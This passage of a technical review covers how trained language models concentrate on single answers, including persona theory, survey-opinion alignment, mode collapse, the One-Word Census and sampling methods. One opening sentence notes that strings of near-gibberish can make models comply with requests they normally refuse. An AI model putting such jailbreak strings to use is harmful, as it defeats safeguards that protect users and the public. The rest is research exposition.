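Marks and colleagues also list behavior that seems to fit no persona. Models that are good at mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly concluded in its reasoning that it is, but began its reply with "No" before correcting itself. Certain strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with requests it normally refuses. They suggest that the model simulates the Assistant badly in these cases, much as a novelist who is wrong about the boiling point of water will give a scientist in the story the wrong figure. This is plausible, but it could account for almost any odd reply, which makes the persona theory harder to refute. It also implies that some unlikely answers are errors and don't express the view of any persona.

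A coin-toss test shows a different limit, which is that a model's probabilities can match the Assistant's preferences even when the user is speaking. The researchers wrote an unfinished user message that promised one task for heads and another for tails, and had the model complete it. In one version, heads led to a probability puzzle and tails to a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it gave a higher probability to the result that led to a task it preferred, while its base model gave each result a probability of about one half. Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities therefore differed from both the frequencies in ordinary text and the odds of a fair coin.

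The Assistant's traits may have leaked into the model's other speakers, or the model itself may have acquired preferences. In a shorter statement, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is confident that the theory captures an important part of current behavior, but less confident that the theory is complete or will remain accurate as post-training grows.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of the mixture. The researchers trained the model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people. In half of the stories, a helpful character habitually talked about bees when someone said not to do something. In the other half, a dismissive character talked about crows in that situation. A second set of stories swapped the animals. The model learned both habits. In ordinary chats afterwards, the Assistant showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations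 and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When a system prompt, the hidden instruction ahead of a conversation, told the model to be dismissive, the dismissive character's habit became the more common one.

The same experiments complicate the persona selection model. The stories were about humans and contained no information about the Assistant, and a habit of mentioning bees is unlikely to belong to any persona from pre-training. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the model instead matches patterns in its internal state, so that a habit carries over to any speaker who resembles the character. The resemblance can be unexpected. In another version, the two kinds of helper differed only in their habit and in the university name on their clothes or belongings. After training, GPT-4.1 showed the habit of the helpers from elite universities in 49.6% of test conversations and the other habit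 in 21.7%. The effect was much weaker in a base model when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary training text, so it may play a smaller part in normal training.

### Reading opinions from option probabilities

Researchers can use opinion surveys to compare a model's minority answers with those of real people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built the OpinionQA test from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They gave each question to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with a letter for each option, and recorded the probability of each letter as the next token. They set aside the option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1. They could then compare the resulting opinion distribution with the answers of the public or of any of 60 demographic groups.

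The comparison takes the order of the options into account, so that "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". For N options,

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability, counted in steps between neighboring options, that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose people choose four options in the proportions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that puts everything on the first option has W = 1.0 and an alignment of 0.67. A model that gives each option 0.25 has W = 0.5 and an alignment of 0.83. The second model scores higher even though it has no information about the question, while the first has correctly identified the most popular answer.

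All nine models matched the American public less well than even the least representative of the 60 groups did. The base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were relatively closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. The newest of them, text-davinci-003, had lower alignment than the base model davinci with both liberals and very conservative people, but the drop was smaller for liberals (from 0.774 to 0.721) than for very conservative people (from 0.772 to 0.661).

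The scores were lower mainly because text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option. For example, it put approval of Joe Biden above 99%, far higher than among actual Democrats. The model had kept the majority views of liberals and moderates but lost the disagreement within these groups. Its opinions came close to theirs when Santurkar and colleagues sharpened the human distributions toward each group's most popular answer.

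The study also tested prompts that indicated the speaker's group through an earlier survey answer, a short self-description, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. Most models moved closer to the group's answers, as the mixture formula predicts, but only modestly, and they still matched some groups better than others.

The base model ada, one of the smallest models in the test, was the best match for every ideological and income group. The calculation above suggests that a nearly flat distribution would produce this pattern, so a base model could score high without having learned what a group thinks.

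### What later studies changed

Later researchers questioned whether the probabilities of option letters are the right thing to measure. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that these probabilities are usually much more concentrated than human opinion, and instead asks the model to write a percentage for each option. Nicole Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025) had found that this method matches human surveys better.

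The two methods can disagree even about the most likely answer. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three post-trained models to answer the World Values Survey as a typical member of each of 66 countries and regions. On average, the option with the highest written percentage differed from the one with the highest letter probability on 37% of questions. The written percentages had better alignment scores (0.84 to 0.88, against 0.77 to 0.80), but the two methods' top answers were about equally close to the top human answers. The written percentages scored better because they were only slightly flatter than real opinion, while the letter probabilities were far too concentrated.

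A flat distribution can also mislead, because it can match a country's answers by coincidence. With no instruction about a country, OLMo-3.1-32B wrote percentages for which Mongolia was the second-closest match among the 66 places, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues explain that Mongolian answers to the survey happen to be nearly uniform. They also point out that written percentages describe what a model knows about a group, while letter probabilities determine which option it picks. A user who asks an open question sees neither the percentages nor the probabilities.

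In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) dropped the lettered options and had models answer 59 questions about the economy in their own words, as if in an interview. Another model then sorted the replies into the survey's categories. They also asked the same models to estimate the percentages directly. The table shows the average total variation distance from the real answers, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Giving every option the same probability would score 0.271.

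| Model family | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, post-trained | Written percentages, base | Written percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were much better at producing a realistic spread of answers, while the post-trained models were better at describing it in two of the three pairs. The base models' sampled answers barely beat a uniform distribution on this measure. But unlike a uniform distribution, which is the same for every group, their answers changed in roughly the right way when the prompt described a Democrat, a Republican or a Protestant. The differences between groups correlated with the real ones at 0.61 to 0.75 and were about 70% as large. In the post-trained models, the correlations were lower, at 0.35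 to 0.59, and the differences were about twice as large as the real ones.

This is better evidence for a mixture of speakers than the overall scores, because it shows that cues about the speaker move the probabilities in the right direction. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the persona selection model could explain why post-training generally improves a model's estimates of opinion but narrows the spread of its sampled answers. A base model can write directly as a Republican respondent, while a post-trained model may write as the Assistant playing one, so its answers all come from one character and vary less. A request for percentages suits the Assistant better, because a helpful assistant answers factual questions from what it knows. Grief-Albert and colleagues acknowledge a simpler possible explanation, that post-training narrows the range of outputs without involving personas,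 and their experiments cannot distinguish between the two.

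## Why trained assistants concentrate on one answer

The narrowing that Grief-Albert and colleagues offer as the simpler explanation is an example of mode collapse, in which a model mostly gives one or a few answers when many would be acceptable. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when a user asks for a random city.

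Repetition alone doesn't prove mode collapse. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France is justifiably confident, because no other answer is acceptable. Contested questions are harder to judge. If a model always takes the same side on the death penalty, people will disagree about whether that is mode collapse or justified confidence, depending on whether they think both sides are reasonable.

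A low temperature also makes answers repetitive, but the user can undo this by setting the temperature back to 1. Mode collapse remains at a temperature of 1 because it is in the model's own probabilities, and raising the temperature further doesn't fix it well. Suppose a model asked for a tree gives "oak" a probability of 95%, nine other trees a combined 4%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens a combined 1%. At a temperature of 1.5, the nine trees rise to only 8%, while the nonsense rises to 59%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found similar distributions in real models, with a few very probable tokens and a long tail of both good and bad ones.

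A model can concentrate on one answer without agreeing with other models. When asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight runs, but most other models didn't. Models could also agree without any of them concentrating on one answer, if they all varied their answers in the same proportions.

### The One-Word Census

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) used very simple questions to measure both repetition and agreement. The October 2026 version covers 105 models from more than twenty developers and has 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." One prompt just asks the model to pick a word, with no category. Parikh put each prompt to each model eight times, with no system prompt and a requested temperature of 1. Because the answers are single words, a program can merge plurals and spelling variants and then count exact matches, without a second model to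 judge which replies mean the same thing.

Each answer receives a surprisal score that depends on how often the other models gave it:

s(a) = −log₂ [(c(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

Here c(a) is the number of times the other models gave answer a, N is the total number of their answers in the category, and V is the number of different answers. Adding 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers, 790 of them "oak", with ten different answers in all. "Oak" then scores 0.09 bits, and a tree that no other model named scores 9.7 bits. A model's overall score is its average across all its answers, and each additional bit means its answers are half as likely among the other models.

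Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model. "Oak" made up 95% of all answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "Sahara" 99% for deserts. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58%. When free to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" in 372 of 816 answers, or 46%. The next most common word, "apple", appeared 44 times. The share of "serendipity" was 49% among the 87 models from major developers, so small models were not responsible for this result.

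The one-word instruction didn't create the pattern either, since "oak" led just as clearly when Parikh removed it. But the most common answer could still depend on the prompt's format. When asked for a painter, the model most often named Picasso with the instruction, at 59%, while the longer replies it gave without the instruction most often began with Vincent van Gogh.

Some of the differences between models came from random sampling rather than from their most likely answers. Parikh repeated the test at a requested temperature of 0, which 58 of the 105 services applied. WizardLM-2's score fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, so its most likely answers were conventional and its unusual ones came from less likely samples. Models also gave more conventional answers when they could reason first. For 25 models that let the user turn reasoning off, the average score was 2.10 bits without it and 1.54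 with the default setting.

Word frequency has some influence on models' answers, but it explains their concentration on one answer poorly. Within a category, more frequent words tended to be more common answers. However, the most common answer was also the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories. Of 828 answers for vegetables, 92% were "carrot" and only 4 were "potato", although "potato" is the more frequent word. If models had chosen among the observed answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have had an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%.

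People also have favorite answers, so Parikh compared the models with published norms in which American undergraduates listed members of various categories in about 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' first responses in 18 of the 20 shared categories. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The table shows how much the two groups differed on particular answers.

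| Answer | Share of students' first responses | Share of models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oak (tree) | 31% | 95% |
| Orange (fruit) | 14% | 0.4% |
| Tomato (vegetable) | 11% | 0.2% |
| Doctor (occupation) | 33% | 32% |
| United States (country) | 66% | 0.2% |

Occupation and country were the two exceptions, the second because the students named their own country. The comparison is not exact, because the students listed as many members of each category as they could while the models gave only one. Counting eight answers per model could also distort it, but the gap was even wider, at 75% against 34%, when Parikh gave each model one vote in the 14 categories with full human data. A broader group of people would probably have varied more than these students.

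Most models that avoided the most common answer gave the same second choice. "Mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and "Tesla" made up 95% of the inventors other than Edison. Ruling out the first answer may therefore just concentrate responses on another one. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), a study of stories by 20 models, likewise reports that banning overused names such as Elara and Elias made the models overuse new ones.

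### Agreement on longer answers

For longer replies, researchers often compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated texts. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 100 open-ended requests from real users, with 50 replies per request from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote word-for-word the same motto for a self-help page.

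Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that these figures lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with replies to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.1 and differ in topic, vocabulary and format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* instead compares replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs were above 0.8 even with a sampling rule designed to increase variety. That is still two to three times the share among replies with different ideas, but the difference is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested. Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated requests as a reference for the scale,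 not as a matched baseline.

The two studies also reached different results for the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of replies, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the comparisons in the original replies. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the replies and weaving in only 3.3%, and many other images appeared rarely. The replies were therefore more concentrated than a split into two clusters would suggest, but other answers still occurred without any special request. Neither study measured how often people choose the river, which is one of the oldest metaphors for time. The One-Word Census includes human norms, but only for one-word answers.

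### How a preference for familiar text sharpens the probabilities

One proposed cause lies in the human ratings that developers use to train assistants. The reward stage looks for a new distribution q that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the earlier distribution p. In symbols, it maximizes

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y) / p(y)]

where the first sum is the average reward and the second, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures the distance from p. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the steps to the solution. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, one adds a term λ(Σ q(y) − 1) and sets the derivative for each reply to zero:

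r(y) − β {log[q(y) / p(y)] + 1} + λ = 0

Solving for q(y) gives the formula from the first section, q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y) / β), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters reward two things, the real usefulness u(y) of a reply and its familiarity. They measure familiarity by the reply's log-probability under the base model:

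r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

The weight α says how much raters favor familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias. Since exp[(α / β) log p(y)] equals p(y) to the power α / β, putting this reward into the solution gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(u(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α / β

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on p(y)^γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution as a temperature below 1 would, except that training makes the change part of the model.

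If three equally useful answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, then γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing by their sum, 0.160, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The chance that the third answer never appears in eight runs rises from 17% to 66%, although no rater considered it worse. Like temperature, typicality bias by itself makes minority answers rarer but doesn't change the order of the answers, so the most likely answer stays the same.

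To test for this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to score the more probable reply higher for helpfulness, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. This is good evidence that raters prefer probable text but weaker evidence that they are biased towards it, because the clearer of two equally correct replies may also be the more probable. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so they can't be used to determine how large γ is in practice.

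### Rewards that favor a single answer

Reward training can concentrate answers even if raters have no preference for familiar text. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* by comparing two answers, a and b, in the same solution:

log[q(a) / q(b)] = log[p(a) / p(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)] / β

If both answers start with the same probability and a earns 0.1 more reward, a perfectly trained model with β = 0.001 would be e¹⁰⁰ times as likely to give a as b. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this value of β as a common setting. The ratio is more than 10⁴³, so the model would in effect never give b.

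Small differences in reward may often be arbitrary. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and compared them with the scores of reward models, the programs that supply the reward during training. The scores tracked the human ratings less well when replies were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. On a contested question, a slight bias in the reward model could therefore stop an assistant from expressing a position that many people consider just as good.

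If a and b receive the same reward, as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem usually do, the last term is zero. Reward training then leaves the imbalance between them unchanged, whatever the value of β. If a started out 15 times as likely as b, it stays 15 times as likely.

Unlike typicality bias, unequal rewards can change which answer is most likely, as in the example in the first section. Whether they do depends on β. Suppose a is 6.7 times as likely as b at first but earns a reward of 0.75 while b earns 1. The two end up equally likely when β is about 0.13, and b becomes the most likely answer only when β is lower.

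Without the KL penalty, nothing in the objective preserves variety. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argues that maximizing reward alone is a flawed objective for language models because it collapses the distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the penalty only counteracts the pressure toward collapse, so developers must tune it carefully. But all these formulas describe the end point of perfect training. Real training stops earlier, so experiments are needed to measure how much variety it removes.

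### Which stage of training matters most

Supervised fine-tuning, the training on example replies that comes before the reward stage, uses the same penalty as pre-training. So if nearly all the examples take the same approach, an accurate model will nearly always take it too.

Some developers publish copies of their models from each stage of training, and Parikh ran the census on three such series. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after supervised fine-tuning. Later stages raised it only to 57%. The largest change in the two smaller series also came from supervised fine-tuning.

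Part of that step is just learning to answer questions, so Parikh also compared the base models' probabilities for about six common answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% expected by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing preferences. This share stayed at 68%, but the probability of the most common answer, relative to the other candidates, rose from 0.44 to 0.58.

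"Serendipity" doesn't fit this account. The base model never gave it in 199 valid answers, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million training examples, where it was the most frequent output of a made-up random-word tool. The habit may have come from these examples, though Parikh didn't test this by training a model without them.

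In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared three training routes that start from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model. They sampled 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the replies' embeddings differed. In the table, preference training is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse reply without a separate reward model. The figures are average percentages of the base model's diversity.

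| Training route | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reward training only) | – | – | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but lost their diversity at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which came from only two other models for Think and from a wider range of sources for Instruct. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from the Think model and regained some diversity. Suppressing the Think models' reasoning did not make their answers more diverse, so the reasoning itself was not the cause. The RL-Zero result shows that reward training doesn't have to cause severe collapse, at least when the rewards come mostly from tasks with checkable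 answers.

Other studies attribute a larger role to preference training. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Mingyi Liu (2026) in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Zhang and colleagues found large losses at both stages when Tülu 3 70B wrote poems. The diversity score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. The first drop is larger in percentage points, but each stage roughly halved the score.

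These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different models, examples and measures. A one-word answer can become fixed early in training while the content of longer replies keeps narrowing. There is fairly strong evidence that no single stage is responsible, since the same method had quite different effects on Think and Instruct. Later training can also widen the range of answers again. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 come from the same pre-training run, but V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the census categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7.

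Some of the lost variety also consisted of wrong answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, the OLMo base model was right in 56% of attempts and the Think model in 93%. Karouzos and colleagues estimated that when they counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. Opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, so researchers can't separate lost errors from lost views in this way.

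### Models that vary too much

Training on examples can also leave a model with too much variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* with the probability that two independent answers are the same, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. Dividing the model's value by that of the target population gives the collision ratio:

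R = Σ q(y)² / Σ p(y)²

If people choose three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two people agree 38% of the time. Two answers sampled from the sharpened distribution in the earlier example (0.78, 0.17 and 0.05) agree 64% of the time, so R is 1.7 and the model is too narrow. A model that gives each answer a probability of one third has an R of 0.88 and is too varied.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small post-trained models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three opinion surveys, three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models repeated themselves more than human programmers did and some less. Further supervised fine-tuning on human answers brought the ratios closer to 1, whether they had started above or below it.

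Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't inherently narrow a model. With few examples, the model can end up with too little or too much variety, and with many, its variety approaches that of the examples. The narrowness of assistants would then come largely from the replies that developers choose to train on, which fits the difference between Think and Instruct. But a ratio of 1 only means the amount of variety is right. A model that swapped the probabilities of the first and third answers would also have a ratio of 1, even though its most likely answer would no longer be the most common view.

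### What happens to the answers that disappear

An answer that never appears in a sample may still have some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal result of reward training with a KL penalty keeps a nonzero probability for every answer that had a nonzero probability before training. This guarantee is weak because even 10⁻⁴³ is nonzero. The proof also doesn't show whether the model has learned the reasons for a view or could explain it.

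In the fruit example, the models almost never named an orange, but they still know that oranges are fruit. Asking for one fruit shows which answer a model picks by default, and its eight picks leave out most of the fruit it knows. The same could be true of political or moral positions, though a model may know that a position exists without being disposed to defend it.

A single measure of diversity can miss a lot when questions are value-laden. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's diversity as measured by embeddings. Yet when Karouzos and colleagues compared its replies using a classifier, contradictions still outweighed agreement. The replies had become alike in wording and themes but still made different claims. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was expressing several positions or was just inconsistent.

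Changing the request gives better evidence that training leaves other answers in place. When Zhang and colleagues asked the DPO version of Tülu for several poems with a probability for each, the poems were about 67% as diverse as the base model's, compared with 24% when they asked for one poem at a time.

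## What repeated sampling and requests for several answers bring out

The simplest way to find a model's minority answers is to run the same prompt many times. If an answer has probability p, one run misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An answer with a probability of 2% has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 runs. Raising that chance to 95% takes 149 runs, because the chance of the answer never appearing is then 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5%.

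| Probability of the answer | Runs for a 50% chance of seeing it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 2% | 35 | 149 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

Estimating an answer's probability takes more runs than seeing the answer once. The standard error of a probability p estimated from n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a researcher needs about 1,225 runs to estimate a probability of 2% with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

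If an answer never appears, the same formula gives an upper limit on its probability. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 runs without the answer, a researcher can be 95% confident that its probability is below 3%. If a million users of a product asked the question, 30,000 of them could still get that answer. The approximation is poor for very few runs, so the exact formula is needed there. In the nuclear scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, an option that a model never chose in five runs could still have had a probability of up to 45%.

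The limit applies only to a given prompt and set of decoding settings. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 can exclude an answer with a probability of 10% before the cutoff. Changing the prompt can matter even more. In the earlier example with two types of speaker, one cue raised the probability of "no" from 0.26 to 0.67.

### Getting more from each run

Researchers who can see token probabilities need fewer runs. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o choose Pampers diapers, Huggies diapers or neither. They kept Huggies at 30 cents, set Pampers at 16 prices from 25 to 40 cents, and ran the prompt 1,000 times at each price. They recorded each choice, found the first token that settled it, such as the "P" after "I would choose", and recorded the probabilities of the alternatives at that point.

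At a temperature of 1 and with no cutoff, the average of these probabilities approaches the share of runs in which the model chooses each brand. Given the text before the deciding token, the recorded probability b is exactly the chance of the choice. But b varies less from run to run than the choice itself, which is always 0 or 1:

variance of the choice = variance of b + average of b(1 − b)

Sun and Zhang needed 383 runs per price to estimate the effect of price to within 5% in 95% of trials when they counted the model's choices. They needed 16 when they used its probabilities instead. With the newer GPT-5.2, using the probabilities took about one-sixth as many runs as counting choices.

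Reading the probabilities should save few runs when a model's reasoning settles the answer in advance. In the earlier example where the reasoning left the probability of "yes" at either 0.99 or 0.02, the variance of the choice is 0.210 and the variance of b is 0.198. Reading the probabilities would save only about 6% of the runs here, because nearly all the variation comes from which line of reasoning the model writes.

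Raising the temperature is a poor substitute for more runs because it brings out nonsense along with rare answers. In the long tail of tokens that Banayeeanzade and colleagues described, a cutoff such as top-p that is strict enough to exclude the bad tokens also removes good ones, and these losses compound over a reply. If a cutoff removes a fifth of the good continuations at each of ten steps, only about 11% of the good replies remain possible. Larger models ranked the tokens slightly better but still had this problem.

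### What a sampled answer proves

In July 2020, soon after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to testers, the writer Gwern tweeted that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern had found that when GPT-3 seemed unable to do something, changing the prompt or the sampling settings usually worked.

A thousand runs without an answer limit its probability to about 0.3% under one prompt, and nobody can run every prompt, which supports the claim about absence. But repeated failures can still be evidence that a model lacks some knowledge, so the rule goes too far when taken strictly. If a model fails under many varied prompts that work for similar questions, missing knowledge becomes the more likely explanation. Searching for a prompt that works can also mislead, because a prompt with enough hints may supply the knowledge itself.

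A correct answer can appear in repeated samples by luck, so its appearance alone doesn't show that the model knows it. Suppose a model gives Mark Bils's true birth date a probability of 0.2%, no more than it gives each of hundreds of wrong dates. The true date still has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 1,500 runs. Lucky guesses are more likely when there are few options. A model that picks at random among four answers has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten runs.

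A correct sample is evidence of knowledge only if guessing would rarely produce it. One correct 40-line proof is enough, but for a question with four options, a researcher has to look at how often the model answers correctly. If it gives the right answer in 20 of 40 runs, luck is an unlikely explanation, since random guessing would do at least that well in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 40 runs. The researcher should still shuffle the options, because a model that tends to pick the first one could produce the same result.

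On contested questions, a sample can prove that a model is able to argue for a position. If one run in 50 produces a coherent case for abolishing inheritance, the model has learned the arguments for it. But a person can write a good case for a view they reject, so the sample alone doesn't show that the model favors the position.

### Asking for several answers in one reply

A user can also ask for several answers at once. This is different from running the prompt several times, because each item in a list depends on the items before it:

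P(a₁, a₂ | x) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁)

A model that names an oak in 95% of separate runs will rarely name it twice in one list, so a request for five trees brings out four alternatives in a single run. But the list doesn't show how likely each answer is, because the oak gets one place, just like a tree that the model would name once in 1,000 runs.

Verbalized sampling, the method Zhang and colleagues used to widen the range of Tülu's poems, is meant to recover this information by having the model give a probability with each answer. VentureBeat gives a one-sentence version of the prompt: "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." A longer version specifies answers from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10. The idea is that typicality bias favors the most familiar reply to any request, which is one particular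 joke when the user requests a joke about coffee, but a varied list when the user requests five jokes with probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on creative writing, simulated dialogue, open-ended questions and training data generation. In creative writing, its results were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety. On questions with many correct answers, it produced more of the correct answers at about the same precision, with frequencies closer to those in the pre-training data.

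Much of this benefit may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers. On simple questions, with up to 100 answers generated, the plain request covered 92.8% of the valid answers with GPT-4o, while the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. The comparison is partly unfair because the original prompt was a system prompt, and GPT-4o covered only 76.3% when the plain request was one too. Still, asking for probabilities did not consistently improve coverage, so its main value would have to be the probabilities themselves.

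### Training a model to give several answers

Ordinary reward training scores one answer at a time, which encourages a model to give its best guess in every run. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, changed the reward so that it applies to a set of answers. The model reasons once and then writes K different answers, each with a confidence qᵢ between 0 and 1. If cᵢ is 1 when answer i is correct and 0 when it isn't, the reward is

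R = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

The first term counts the correct answers, and a separate formatting reward discourages repetition. The second term rewards accurate confidences. If an answer is correct with probability c, the expected penalty for stating a confidence of q is c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q², which is lowest when q = c. A simpler version of the training leaves out the confidences.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical cases in which several diagnoses were plausible. The table compares three ways of getting three diagnoses, using the version of the training without confidences. The score for correct diagnoses rises with the number of accepted diagnoses in a set.

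| Method | Score for correct diagnoses | Tokens used | Accuracy of a single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on single answers, run three times | 0.62 | 1,191 | 50% |
| Trained on single answers, asked for three | 0.67 | 695 | 42% |
| Trained on sets of three | 0.79 | 677 | 42% |

For the first method, the single answer comes from one of the three runs, chosen at random. For the other two, it is the first answer in the list. Training on sets found more of the plausible diagnoses than prompting alone did, but a user who reads only the first answer would be better off with the ordinary model. On programming tasks, by contrast, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 29% to 49%, and the model used less than half as many tokens.

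The stated confidences were less reliable when the model often had no correct answer to offer. In one example, the model suggested tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis with confidences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. These add up to 1, which leaves no probability for any other disease. The model's confidences also tended to add up to 1 on trivia questions from which Puri and colleagues had removed some of the necessary information, even though its three answers included the correct one less than 30% of the time. Training didn't correct this, although lower confidences would have earned a higher reward.

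The method also needs a list of accepted answers. A dataset can supply one for a medical case, but for a political question someone would have to decide which positions belong on the list, and training would teach the model to reproduce that decision.

### Whether stated probabilities match the model's own

When a model writes "30%" next to an answer, the number could describe the world, the opinions of some group, or how often the model would give that answer. Nicole Meister and colleagues showed in survey experiments that written percentages can be useful for describing a group's opinions. These percentages are much less reliable for describing the model's own behavior.

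*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, tested a dozen openly available models on dice, coins and simple choices. For a fair die, the researchers asked a multiple-choice question about the probability of one face. They also had the models continue a text that ended with "The die lands on face", and recorded the probability they gave each possible number. Most models answered the question correctly, and the large ones made almost no errors. But the continuations usually favored the first face. When the text described "Left" and "Right" as equally likely, Llama-3-70B strongly favored "Left".

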